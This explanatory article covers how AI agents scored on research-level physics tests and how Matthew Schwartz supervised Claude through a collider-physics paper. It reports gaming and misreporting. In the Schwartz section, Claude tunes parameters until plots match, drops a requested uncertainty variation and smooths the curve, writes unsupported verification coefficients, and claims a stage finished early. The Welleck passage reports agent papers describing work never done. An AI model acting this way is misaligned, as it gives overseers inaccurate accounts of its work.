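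The format suits some fields better than others. Half of the 50 problems come from quantum field theory, particle physics, scattering amplitudes, holography and gravity, partly because quantum field theory has many checkable calculations and partly because the organisers invited people they knew.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026) is designed to test more of the research process. Its 56 tasks come from 42 physicists' own research and cover computational and experimental physics as well as theory. An agent has to review the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a manuscript. Automatic checks cover results with a definite value, and for the rest the physicists wrote rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. A rubric can reward a sound plan or a clear argument, which can't be checked against a single value. But its author has to decide in advance what good work looks like, so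 an agent may lose marks for a better approach that the author didn't expect.

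## How AI agents scored on 50 unpublished research problems

In spring 2026 Raju gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model's answer was wrong, though closer than he expected, and it corrected the answer after a few hints, according to 虎嗅网's second article. Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli, a researcher at Google DeepMind, then spent about half a year collecting such problems from other physicists. According to Chang, they expected most of the problems to be too hard for AI. By October GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of the 50, and several contributors had found mistakes in their own answers.

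### Five agents, two runs each

Chandra and colleagues tested five agents, each a model running in a harness: Astra in Codex, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's Antigravity, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex, and GLM 5.3 in Claude Code. DeepSeek and GLM are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Each agent received a problem as a single prompt and got no hints afterwards. It worked on a rented virtual machine with two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, less than most laptops have. The team set no limit on tokens or money, but it stopped any task that took longer than eight hours and counted it as a failure. However, agents had 20 hours in total for a set of four linked problems about electrons in atoms and crystals.

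Each agent did one run with web search and one without. Without search, it could still write and run programs, but its only outside connection was to the company that hosted its model. An automated analysis of the agents' logs found no case of an agent getting around this restriction.

| Agent | Solved with search | Solved without search | Cost per problem with search (US dollars) | Cost per problem without search (US dollars) |
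|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 2.33 | 1.90 |
| Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 4.81 | 5.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 1.90 | 1.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 6.23 | 7.43 |

The table ranks combinations of model and harness, the software built around a model. DeepSeek and GLM ran in harnesses that OpenAI and Anthropic had built for their own models, and Chandra and colleagues note that other pairings might do better. Google's entry was a Flash model, one of the company's faster, cheaper models.

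All five agents solved ten of the problems in both runs, which would be unlikely if the set had been filtered to defeat AI. Accounts differ on how the organisers chose the problems. 虎嗅网 reports that they had to make the problems harder with each new generation of models. Chandra and colleagues write that they asked the experts for the hardest problems they could think of, but did not reject any merely because an agent could solve it.

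Only Astra and Opus solved the Page time problem and four others, and they solved all five in both runs. With search, Astra failed only on the curve whose equation contained delays and fractional derivatives, a problem that no agent solved.

### What an answer costs

With search, 36 of the 50 problems cost Astra less than 3 dollars each. The most expensive problem, which is about heavy particles drifting around two whirlpools and requires long simulations, cost 10.30 dollars. The Page time problem, which had taken Raju about a day, cost 1.78 dollars.

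DeepSeek used 27 times as many tokens as Astra, but its tokens are so cheap that it cost about a third as much per problem. The total cost per correct answer was $1.39 for DeepSeek and $2.37 for Astra. DeepSeek is still a poor bargain for most physicists, because nearly half its answers were wrong. A physicist who doesn't already know the answers has to find out which ones are wrong, and an hour of checking costs far more than the dollar saved per correct answer.

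The table gives list prices, at which GLM is the most expensive agent. The organisers had a subscription and paid 180 dollars for both GLM runs together, or 1.80 dollars per attempt.

### From 60 percent to 98 percent

Kagan-Kans reports that Raju presented preliminary results at a colloquium in September, in which leading models solved about 60 percent of the problems. Astra later scored nearly 90 percent on the completed set. This rise is a poor measure of how fast AI improved, because the September models were tested on an unfinished set and against reference answers that the organisers had not yet corrected. Wrong reference answers would have lowered their scores. At least some of those models were probably also older, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only on 22 September.

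The rest of the rise, from nearly 90 to 98 percent, came from corrections to the contributors' solutions. The organisers gave Astra these solutions for the problems it still seemed to have wrong and asked where it had made mistakes. Astra replied that the errors were in the contributors' solutions. The contributors then checked their calculations and repeatedly found small mistakes, and every corrected answer matched Astra's. Karch told Kagan-Kans that one of the wrong answers was his.

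*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes Raju describing the first score as "in the late eighties". On 50 problems that means 43 or 44 correct, so the contributors probably revised five or six answers. Wrong reference answers are common in physics tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that experts examined answers marked wrong on six other tests and traced most of them to faults in the tests or the grading.

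If five or six of the 50 reference answers were wrong at first, the contributors' error rate was 10 to 12 percent, compared with 2 percent for Astra. Tabarrok, an economist, goes a little too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the standard for testing the experts, because Astra's objection led to a correction only after a contributor had found the mistake. The comparison is also unfair to the contributors, many of whom were adapting an old calculation as a favour to the organisers, without the checking they would do before publishing. Still, these are the people best placed to get the answers right, and Chandra and colleagues have good grounds for saying that the best agents now calculate as well as world experts.

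### Did the corrections favour Astra?

Chandra and colleagues describe going back to the contributors only when an agent's answer differed from the reference. They do not mention rechecking answers that matched, so if both were wrong, Astra would have kept the credit. Corrections of this kind can only raise its score.

Astra gets an undeserved mark only if it and the contributor both reached the same wrong answer. Suppose contributors are wrong on 11 percent of problems, Astra is wrong on 5 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would then be wrong on about half a percent of problems, or an average of about a quarter of a problem in a set of 50. Even when both were wrong, their answers would usually differ, because most of the answers are long decimals or sequences of numbers.

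The contributor's and the agent's mistakes can be related, though. If a published paper contains a wrong formula, both may have used it. Some contributors also had help from AI tools, so a model's mistake could have entered the reference answer and then reappeared in the agent's. Estimating how often this happened would require redoing some of the answers on which the two agree. A small first check would be to have a second expert recalculate ten of them, chosen at random.

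The corrections are probably right, though a contributor who already knows Astra's answer may look for a mistake only until the two numbers match. The grades for individual problems provide a check, because they show when Opus, a model from another company, reached the same answer. In at least one of its two runs, Opus matched the final reference answer on 48 of the 50 problems, all except the curve, which nobody solved, and the series for π. Opus therefore agreed with Astra and the contributor on every corrected answer, except possibly the one about π. The two models learned from much of the same literature and could share a misconception, but they are unlikely to have made the same error deep inside a calculation.

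The π series is also one of the two problems with incomplete prompts, for which the organisers accepted more than one convention. Without these two problems, Astra scores 47 of 48 and Opus 45 of 48, so this leniency barely affects the scores.

### How the agents went wrong

With search, Opus failed on four problems, including the curve. For the whirlpool problem, it found the paper the contributor had based the question on and used that paper's starting conditions, although the prompt specified different ones. Without search, it used the prompt's conditions and solved the problem. For the π series, it reached the same wrong conclusion in both runs about how fast the series converges, meaning how quickly adding more terms brings the total closer to π. On a quantum field theory problem, it repeatedly hit its output limit and never gave a valid answer, but it solved the problem without search.

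Without search, Astra missed three problems that it had solved with search, wrongly rejecting two as impossible. It spent $2.44 on the three, compared with $8.99 with search. In the run with search, its attempt at the curve cost 42 cents, the least it spent on any problem. Astra seems to fail mainly by giving up early. If so, a physicist could often fix the failure by telling it to try again, which the rules of the test did not allow. Chandra and colleagues believe that such feedback would substantially improve even the weakest agents.

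The other three agents made some mistakes that an expert would have noticed at once. For the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM found the right paper but copied its five-dimensional formulas, although the problem has four dimensions. Without search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all calculated areas of surfaces as if they were lengths of curves, which would have been right in three dimensions. For a problem about the lowest frequencies at which a field can vibrate around a black-hole-like object, GLM wrongly claimed in both runs that the problem was equivalent to a different one.

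One early mistake can also lower a score by several points. In the four linked problems about atoms and crystals, GLM made a sign error early in its run with search, and the error spread to all four answers. In its run without search, it solved all four. GLM appears to do better without the web because of this error. On the other 46 problems, it solved 21 with search and 22 without.

### What the agents know without looking it up

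Together, the five agents succeeded in 177 of 250 attempts with search and 174 without. Chandra and colleagues find this remarkable because many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from papers that most prompts did not include. They conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

The averages alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Without search, 22 of the 250 results went from correct to wrong, and 19 went from wrong to correct. Web access clearly did some harm as well as good, as when Opus took its starting conditions from the wrong place. If the good and the harm roughly cancel, the average will hardly change, even if search matters a great deal for some problems.

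Individual problems provide more convincing evidence. The problem about a field's lowest frequencies uses symbols that only a 2016 paper defines. Astra and Opus solved it without search, so they must have learned the paper's notation in training. DeepSeek solved it only when it could search. The two leading models therefore seem to remember this kind of detail much better than the others.

Even a model that remembered the literature could not have remembered the answers from it, because nobody had published them. The run without search also rules out that the agents got their high scores simply by finding the answers online. An answer could still have reached a model's training data through a contributor's conversation with a chatbot.

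### How far the scores can be trusted

To save time and money, the organisers did not repeat any of the runs. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a second run would probably give slightly different totals. By a standard calculation, the 95 percent interval is roughly 90 to 99.6 percent for Astra's score of 49 out of 50, and roughly 81 to 97 percent for Opus's 46. The two intervals overlap, and the lead of three problems could be luck. If the two models were equally good, then on the three problems where their results differed, one of them would get all three right and the other none a quarter of the time.

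These intervals treat the problems as a random sample from theoretical physics, but the organisers had invited people they knew. This hardly matters for Astra, which solved nearly everything, but it matters a lot for the weaker agents. With search, Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM together got 20 of 24 answers right on random processes, biological physics and systems out of equilibrium, 16 of 33 on holography, gravity and cosmology, and 2 of 9 on lattice theories, in which physicists replace continuous space with a grid of points. Inviting different people could have raised or lowered Gemini's 68 percent considerably.

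The problems also have a limited range of difficulty. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less without AI, so a score of 98 percent is little evidence of how an agent would do on a calculation that would take the same expert a year. The graders also checked only the final numbers, so an agent could have got the right number from a faulty derivation. In the organisers' experience, Astra often gets the intermediate physics right as well, but they did not grade those steps.

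Netrapalli's job at Google DeepMind is a conflict of interest, as was Raju's sabbatical there, but Google's agent came only third. Astra, Opus and Gemini also helped write the code for the test and analyse the results, so the systems being tested had a part in their own evaluation. Anyone can repeat the test with the published problems and code.

### Why there will be no second version

When Raju found out that Astra had solved almost everything, he slept badly for a couple of nights. Kagan-Kans describes Raju's feelings as a mixture of astonishment, excitement and fear. Raju told him that there would be no second version of the test, because the contributors had already sent the hardest problems they could.

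A harder version would be difficult to grade. The test relies on reference answers that are more accurate than the agents', but in this set the first reference answers were less accurate than Astra's. People would presumably make more mistakes on harder problems, so the organisers would spend most of their time finding out who was right. They could instead collect more puzzles like the curve, but decided against it because they wanted problems that physicists meet in their research.

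The other option is to give agents questions that nobody has answered. Raju objects that one can keep asking about open research, "but that's not an evaluation". *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes an attempt to make it one. Scientists at US Department of Energy national laboratories each supplied a paper, an unpublished idea for a follow-up, and a list of conditions that a good follow-up must meet. These conditions replace a reference answer. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, on subjects including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

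Welleck's test shows that open research can be graded, at least roughly, if scientists can say in advance what a good result must contain. Its score is not directly comparable with the score on Raju's test, because it covers different fields and requires a whole paper instead of a number. Inventing results doesn't help an agent in Raju's test, where the number is either right or wrong, but in a paper on an open question, invented results go unnoticed unless somebody compares the claims with the agent's records.

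## Why other physics tests reported lower scores

For most of 2026, public tests gave AI models much lower physics scores than the 98 percent that GPT-6 Astra reached in Raju's test. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 percent on CritPt (pronounced "critical point"), the best-known test of research-level physics, and that Astra did no better. Physicists who used such models in their work had a much higher opinion of them.

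Each CritPt problem already states what to calculate, so trouble deciding what to calculate can't explain a low score on the test. Sous, who works at Yale University, first considered that explanation, on the view that physics is mostly about making such decisions and AI may be bad at them. This might explain why AI has made few discoveries in physics.

### CritPt

More than 50 physicists wrote CritPt's 71 problems, basing them on their own research. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) compare the problems' difficulty to that of a warm-up exercise a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Raju's problems are at roughly the same level. The two sets differ more in subject. About a third of CritPt's problems involve condensed matter, mainly the physics of solids and liquids, and only 14 percent involve high-energy physics.

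As in Raju's test, the problems are unpublished and their answers are hard to guess. An answer can be a number, a formula or a short Python function that the grading program runs on test cases. When a question has a yes-or-no answer, the physicists ask several related questions and give credit only if all the answers are right. They published the solution to one problem as an example and kept the other 70 private. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, experts spent more than 40 hours on average reviewing each problem.

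The first scores were very low. GPT-5 solved 4.0 percent of the problems, or 11.7 percent when it could run code and search the web. In November 2025, The Decoder reported 9.1 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2026, Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), a system that splits a problem among several AI agents, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 17.7 to 31.4 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 32.3 percent without such a system.

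After that, the scores barely moved. Claude Fable 5.2 led the public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, in November 2026 with 35.7 percent. The remaining problems may be too hard for AI, but many wrong reference answers could also cause a plateau like this, because a better model's correct answer is marked wrong when the reference is wrong.

### What experts found in the answers marked wrong

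To find out which explanation was right, Sous and colleagues had physicists examine six tests. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics consist mostly of exercises at the level of university courses and physics olympiads. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory) and CritPt.

The reviewers sorted the failures into three categories. In a model error, the question and the reference answer were sound, but the model answered incorrectly. In a grader error, the model was right, but the grading program marked it wrong. The third category combines wrong reference answers with unclear questions, so the study doesn't report a separate share for each.

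| Test | Faulty question or reference answer | Grader error | Model error | GPT-5.6 Sol before (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

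For the first four tests, physics doctoral students reviewed 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. They blamed the question or the reference answer for 57 percent of these, the grader for 38 percent and the model for 5 percent. For the last two tests, specialists reviewed every question they could, regardless of the model's answer, which came to all 50 in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt. They could not count grader errors because they had no record of how the original graders had marked each answer.

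Some of the faults are basic. One PHYBench question is about the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are the same number, but the grading program compared how the two expressions were written and gave the model no credit. A PRISM-Physics question has three options for how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but gives neither its speed nor the distance. The model replied that the time could not be determined, and the grader marked it wrong.

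An HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars had a reference answer of −√2. This is impossible because the answer is one value of 1 − cos θ divided by another, and neither can be negative. The question's author had the right algebra but made a mistake in the last line, which should have given 2 − √2. CritPt's faults are subtler, and are often unstated conventions like those in Raju's test. One problem asks for the energy of a model of a magnet without defining the variables that represent its spins. Physicists commonly define them in two ways, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

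Two of the students reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and chose the same category for 71 percent of them. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, one student blamed the model. Even if that student was right every time, the model was at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14 percent. A bigger worry is that the students also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which could have led both to make the same mistake.

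### Averages and best attempts

GPT-5.6 Sol makes mistakes more often than the 5 percent might suggest. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and the students reviewed only the questions it failed every time. Their review therefore left out its mistakes on sound questions that it sometimes got right. After the corrections, the model still gave a wrong answer in about a fifth of its attempts on HLE-Physics.

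The study reports two scores that treat such occasional mistakes differently. Suppose a model attempts ten problems four times each. It solves five of them every time, four of them twice, and the last one never. It succeeds in 28 of 40 attempts, so its average score, called mean@4, is 70 percent. It solves nine of the ten problems at least once, so its pass@4 is 90 percent.

On the 54 CritPt problems that remained after the review, GPT-5.6 Sol has a pass@4 of 94.4 percent and a mean@4 of 87.5 percent. Only the mean@4 is comparable to a score from a single run, such as Astra's 98 percent on Raju's problems, because a single run gives the model one chance per problem. Reaching the pass@4 rate in practice requires someone to recognise the right answer among four. A physicist who can check an answer quickly, for instance by substituting it into an equation, may get close to that rate, but without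 a quick check the mean is a better guide to what to expect.

GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures have more to do with reading the question and checking assumptions than with algebra. In one HLE-Physics problem, the correct answer is the sum of 48, 16 and 128. The model found all three numbers in each of its four attempts, but added their reciprocals each time. In another problem, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it used a rule about the centre of mass to work out where the pieces land. The rule applies to the positions of all the pieces at one moment, but they can hit the ground at different times.

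### What happens when experts drop the faulty questions

Experts removed 86 of the 202 questions from HLE-Physics, which alone could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3 percent to 78.7 percent after the correction. The original score is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers. If none of those were to the removed questions, the same answers would score 82 percent on the remaining 116.

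The corrected score can still be right, because nobody should lose marks on a question with a wrong reference answer. But it may be for an easier test. Questions that are hard for a model are often hard for their authors too, so the hardest questions may be the most likely to have wrong reference answers. The students also looked for faults only among the questions the model had failed, so an unclear question stayed in if the model happened to pick the intended meaning.

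Sous and colleagues reply that the model often solved the removed questions correctly, so they were not simply the ones it couldn't do. Two of the other tests provide better evidence that the scores didn't rise just because hard questions were removed. Dropping the faulty PRISM-Physics questions would have raised the score only from 13 to about 18 percent, and most of the rise to 94.6 percent came from better grading. For CMT-Benchmark, experts repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions and dropped one, and the score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. A repair can make a question slightly easier by adding a missing assumption, but the test still covers the same physics.

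### Why the CritPt score rose so much

The repairs to CritPt's problems made little difference to the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 82.6 percent on the 56 reviewed problems in their original wording. Even if it had failed all 14 unreviewed problems, it would have averaged 66 percent on the full set, twice its leaderboard score. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the two teams ran and graded the test.

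GPT-5.6 Sol had tools in the Yale study, while the leaderboard runs the original CritPt without a harness. Tools can't fully explain the gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in either case and still scored 54.6 percent in the Yale study, compared with 17.7 percent on the leaderboard. The Yale team also used different reference answers. CritPt's official solutions are private, so the reviewers solved the problems themselves, with one expert responsible for each. They could use AI tools as long as they verified the results, so a reference answer could in principle contain an AI's mistake that the tested model also made.

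The CritPt team has since revised the problems, which makes that worry less serious. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that when the revised version came out, seven leading models each solved the same 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts. Those 30 make up 43 percent of the test, which is more than any model scores on the whole original. Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40 problems in its overall ranking, and Astra averaged 72 percent on them in October. If Astra always solves the easier 30 as well, its score on all 70 would be 84 percent, close to what the Yale team found for GPT-5.6 Sol.

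The revised test also lets models run code, so the better score is partly due to tools. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the 40 hard problems, so its score there should be above Astra's 72 percent. But it gets 35.7 percent on the original CritPt, even though that version includes the easier problems. The scores on the original leaderboard therefore greatly understate how well AI does physics.

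### Grading the derivation

All the scores so far depend on final answers, which a model can also get right by remembering them or by making two mistakes that cancel. A physicist who wants to publish a result, or apply it to a slightly different case, needs to know that each step follows and under what conditions. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can show this. Its 106 problems have 504 parts, and graders mark each part right or wrong using a list of what a sound solution must include.

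In 63 of the problems, the model has to derive a published result without tools or access to the source paper. One is about how a scattering amplitude changes when the collision also emits a very low-energy graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. The final formula is in the literature, so a model could write it down from memory. But to get full marks, it has to derive the formula in four stages from the expression in the problem statement.

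GPT-5.6 Sol completed 43 of the 63 problems, or 68 percent, the best result of the five models tested. It got 88 percent of the parts right, averaged over the problems. The problems have 4.4 parts on average, so if its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have completed only about 58 percent of the problems. A score for complete derivations will nearly always be lower than a score for final answers, even if the model's physics is equally good.

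The models failed in different ways. Of the 31 parts that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong, 20 had a missing or unsupported argument, such as a result stated without the required derivation. Some of these could have earned full marks on a test that grades only final answers. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 more often got a sign or coefficient wrong, which accounts for 29 of its 47 errors.

The other 43 problems change something in a published paper, and the model has to work out what follows. One starts from a result about two solutions of an equation merging into one. In the new version, four solutions merge at once, so the formulas for an isolated pair no longer apply. A model that doesn't notice this can get the wrong answer without making any calculation errors.

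The five models tried these problems without tools and with software for algebra and literature searches. With the tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete solutions rose from 74 to 79 percent, and DeepSeek v4 Pro's rose from 56 to 77 percent. Zhang and colleagues then compared the errors in 209 pairs of answers, each pair being one model's answers to the same problem with and without tools.

| Type of error | Without tools | With tools |
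|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 |
| Missing or unsupported argument | 74 | 50 |
| Derivation | 28 | 16 |

Calculation errors nearly halved with tools, while conceptual errors stayed about the same. This makes sense, since running a program can reveal a wrong coefficient but usually won't reveal that a formula doesn't apply to the problem. But the models also had different amounts of time to reason with and without tools, so tools may not explain the whole difference. Each wrong part was also counted under only one main type of error, so when tools removed a calculation error, a conceptual error in the same part may have been counted instead.

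PHYRD could have faults too. Its reference solutions were checked against the source papers and, where possible, by computer. But experts also wrote CMT-Benchmark, and the Yale reviewers found faults in 30 of its 50 questions. A list of required arguments leaves more room for mistakes than a single number does. An outside reviewer could start with the six of the 63 reproduction problems that no model completed. The models tested are also a generation behind, since GPT-5.6 Sol came before Astra, so today's best agents would probably score above 68 percent.

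### Reproducing whole papers

An even harder test is to give an agent a published paper and have it reproduce the numerical results from scratch. In spring 2026, researchers at Peking University tried this with PRBench, a set of physics papers whose results come from computer modelling and simulation. No agent reproduced all the results of even one paper within the permitted error. The best agent, GPT-5.3 running in Codex, scored 34 percent overall, a score that includes marks for understanding the paper and writing code.

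The agents could answer questions about the papers' methods, but papers rarely include every numerical choice, and the agents filled the gaps badly. One paper required a full model of an atomic nucleus, in which the particles affect one another. The agent replaced it with a single particle in a fixed field, a standard exercise for students. Other agents confused an old paper's notation with modern notation, or got a sign wrong. They also tended to assume that a program was correct if it ran without an error message. Some wrote correct simulations that were too slow to finish on the computers provided.

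Later agents do better on comparable work, though the tests differ. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that experts took from scientific practice, 17 of them in the physical sciences. An agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every check. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 63 percent for Astra and 59 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Those averages also cover biology, mathematics and other subjects, so running PRBench again with Astra would measure progress in physics more directly.

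Open problems remain much harder. Sous and colleagues gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of set-up that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics, and as of September had not fully solved any of the problems.

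## Supervising one long calculation: Schwartz's collider paper

In most of these tests, an agent gets a problem and no further help. A physicist who uses an agent for research can read its work along the way and send it back, as a supervisor does with a student. Matthew Schwartz worked this way with Claude Opus 4.5 in the last two weeks of December 2025 and recorded what the work required. The paper came out on 5 January 2026, and in March Schwartz described the project on Anthropic's website. Anthropic had an interest in publicising a success, but Schwartz is frank about the failures, listing six things that Claude did badly and four that it did well.

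### The shape of a collision

When an electron collides with a positron, its antiparticle, the two can turn into a quark and an antiquark, which fly apart in opposite directions. Each produces a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Sometimes a quark also emits a gluon, the particle that carries the strong nuclear force, and a third jet appears. The C-parameter describes the shape of all this debris with one number between 0 and 1:

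C = (3/2) Σ |pᵢ| |pⱼ| sin²θᵢⱼ / (Σ |pᵢ|)²

Here |pᵢ| is the size of particle i's momentum and θᵢⱼ is the angle between particles i and j. The sum in the numerator runs over all ordered pairs, so it includes every pair twice. Counting each pair only once would change the prefactor from 3/2 to 3.

When two particles fly apart back to back, the angle between them is 180 degrees, its sine is zero, and C = 0. Three particles with equal momentum p, 120 degrees apart, form six ordered pairs. Each pair contributes p² × 3/4, for a total of 4.5p². The denominator is (3p)², or 9p², so C = 1.5 × 4.5/9 = 3/4. Debris spread evenly in all directions gives C = 1.

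A collision that produces three particles cannot have C above 3/4. The particles' momenta must cancel, so they lie in a single plane, and the symmetric arrangement gives the highest C possible in a plane. *Heavy Jet Mass in Hadronic Higgs Decays* (2026) describes the same arrangement as the edge for a related measure of shape. A collision with C above 3/4 needs at least four particles, with some momentum pointing out of the plane.

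Experimenters have measured how often each value of C occurs. *Testing and Tuning the Interleaved QCD+QED+EW Angular-Ordered Shower in Herwig 7* (2026), for instance, compares a simulation program's predictions with data from the ALEPH experiment at CERN. Few collisions have C above 3/4, so the data there are sparse.

### Where the usual approximation fails

Theorists calculate this distribution as a series in α_s, the strength of the strong force, which is about 0.118 at ALEPH's energy. The first approximation allows one gluon, so the predicted curve stops at C = 3/4. It drops abruptly there because C changes very little near its maximum, as height does near the top of a hill, so many slightly different arrangements have a C just below 3/4.

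The second approximation allows a fourth particle. The curve now continues past 3/4, but right next to the edge it rises to infinity. The largest term there, as a multiple of the cliff's height, is

L = (α_s/2π) × (17/3) × ln²c, with c = (8/3)(C − 3/4).

As C approaches 3/4, c approaches zero and the logarithm grows without limit. Even a very weak gluon can push a collision's value of C just past 3/4, and a collision can emit any number of them, so an approximation that allows only one extra particle breaks down.

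Resummation adds up the largest terms from every order of the series. In the simplest version, these terms form the exponential series 1 − L + L²/2 − …, which equals e^(−L). The second approximation keeps only 1 − L, which gives the curve a height of L, while resummation gives 1 − e^(−L). The table shows both heights as multiples of the cliff's height, using only the largest logarithm at each order.

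| C | Second approximation | After resummation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 0.76 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.751 | 3.74 | 0.98 |
| 0.7501 | 7.21 | 1.00 |

The resummed curve joins the top of the cliff and slopes down from there, a shape that physicists call a Sudakov shoulder. Catani and Webber worked out this simplest version in 1997. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) also includes the next-largest logarithms. Its core is a factorization theorem, a formula that splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. One part describes how the three energetic particles arise, three describe the radiation inside the jets, and one, the soft part, describes the weak radiation between the jets.

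Schwartz had helped develop this method for two related measures of shape, thrust and heavy jet mass. He chose the kind of problem he gives second-year graduate students, with established methods and a clear end point, and was confident he could solve it himself.

### From one prompt to 102 tasks

Schwartz first gave all the leading models a single prompt asking for the entire paper, including the theorem's derivation, a comparison with earlier results, checks against simulations, and a final plot with uncertainties. Every model failed badly.

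He then looked for a series of prompts that would work. His rules were to give Claude only text instructions, never edit its files and never paste in his own calculations, although he could paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini. *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) reports that Schwartz meanwhile did his own calculations to check Claude's. Most physicists who delegate a calculation would want to avoid doing it themselves, so they would have a harder time finding the mistakes.

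Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed a plan, and Schwartz had them merge the best ideas. Claude then divided the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages, from the geometry of the collision to the write-up. Working in Claude Code, it wrote a results file for each task and a summary for each stage. Claude could then look up its earlier work in these files instead of relying on a long conversation, which a model can lose track of.

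The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours, and Schwartz had to supervise it. Claude wrote that it was ready for the second stage after finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. Later it crashed in the middle of a task and lost its context, and it tried to merge two tasks into one. Schwartz told it to do one task at a time and show him each summary before continuing.

After three days, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional until Schwartz read it closely.

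### Comparing the formula with simulations

Claude was good at the practical work. It compiled EVENT2, an old program that simulates these collisions, wrote scripts to analyse the output, and suggested statistical tests. It had more trouble with factors of two and with sorting the results into intervals of C, but after a few tries it produced a plot in which theory and simulation agreed very well.

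EVENT2 follows the same theory up to the second approximation, so its curve has the same unphysical spike and can be used to test the formula. Claude subtracted the predicted logarithms from the simulated distribution. If their coefficients were wrong, the remainder would still shoot up or down near the edge. In the published version, it is smooth right up to the edge. The test is quite sensitive, since at C = 0.754 a 10 percent error in the largest coefficient would change the remainder by about 70 percent.

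However, EVENT2 cannot test the higher-order terms that resummation adds. Schwartz relied on checks within the theory to test them. For example, setting all the resummation's energy scales equal switches it off, and the new formula must then reproduce the second approximation.

### Results adjusted to look right

Schwartz examined the first draft and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters until its plots matched, instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. He questioned a term containing ln 3, and Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem".

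The plot with uncertainties was worse. Physicists estimate the uncertainty of such a prediction by varying energy scales that would not affect an exact answer. If the result changes a lot, the terms they have left out are probably important. Schwartz had asked for the standard variations, but Claude dropped one that it decided made the uncertainty too large, then smoothed the curve. The plot looked excellent, so inspecting it would not have revealed the problem. The published uncertainty band covers 495 combinations of settings and extends 15 to 20 percent in each direction near the shoulder.

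Claude also wrote documents meant to verify its formulas, but they contained coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. When Schwartz asked it to implement a more precise version of the resummation, it simplified the formula to resemble other examples. The simplified code passed one check only because it multiplied the expected answer by a factor that was 1 in that case. Discovering this took hours of debugging.

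### A wrong formula at the centre

The most serious mistake was in the factorization theorem, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied part of the theorem from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz did not notice the mistake at first.

The mistake was in the part of the theorem that describes radiation inside the jets. The standard function for this radiation depends only on a jet's mass, which is enough for thrust and heavy jet mass, but near the C-parameter's shoulder the direction in which a jet widens matters too. A jet that widens out of the plane of the three jets pushes C past 3/4, while one that widens within the plane does not. Schwartz told Claude that this part was wrong and that it had to derive a new function from first principles. Claude then corrected the theorem and recalculated everything that followed.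 The instruction was only a couple of sentences long, but Schwartz had needed hours to make sure he had found the problem.

The soft part had a similar error. Claude had asserted, without deriving it, that a weak gluon raises C in proportion to its energy. The correct increase is

δC = (3/2)(ω/Q) sin²ψ

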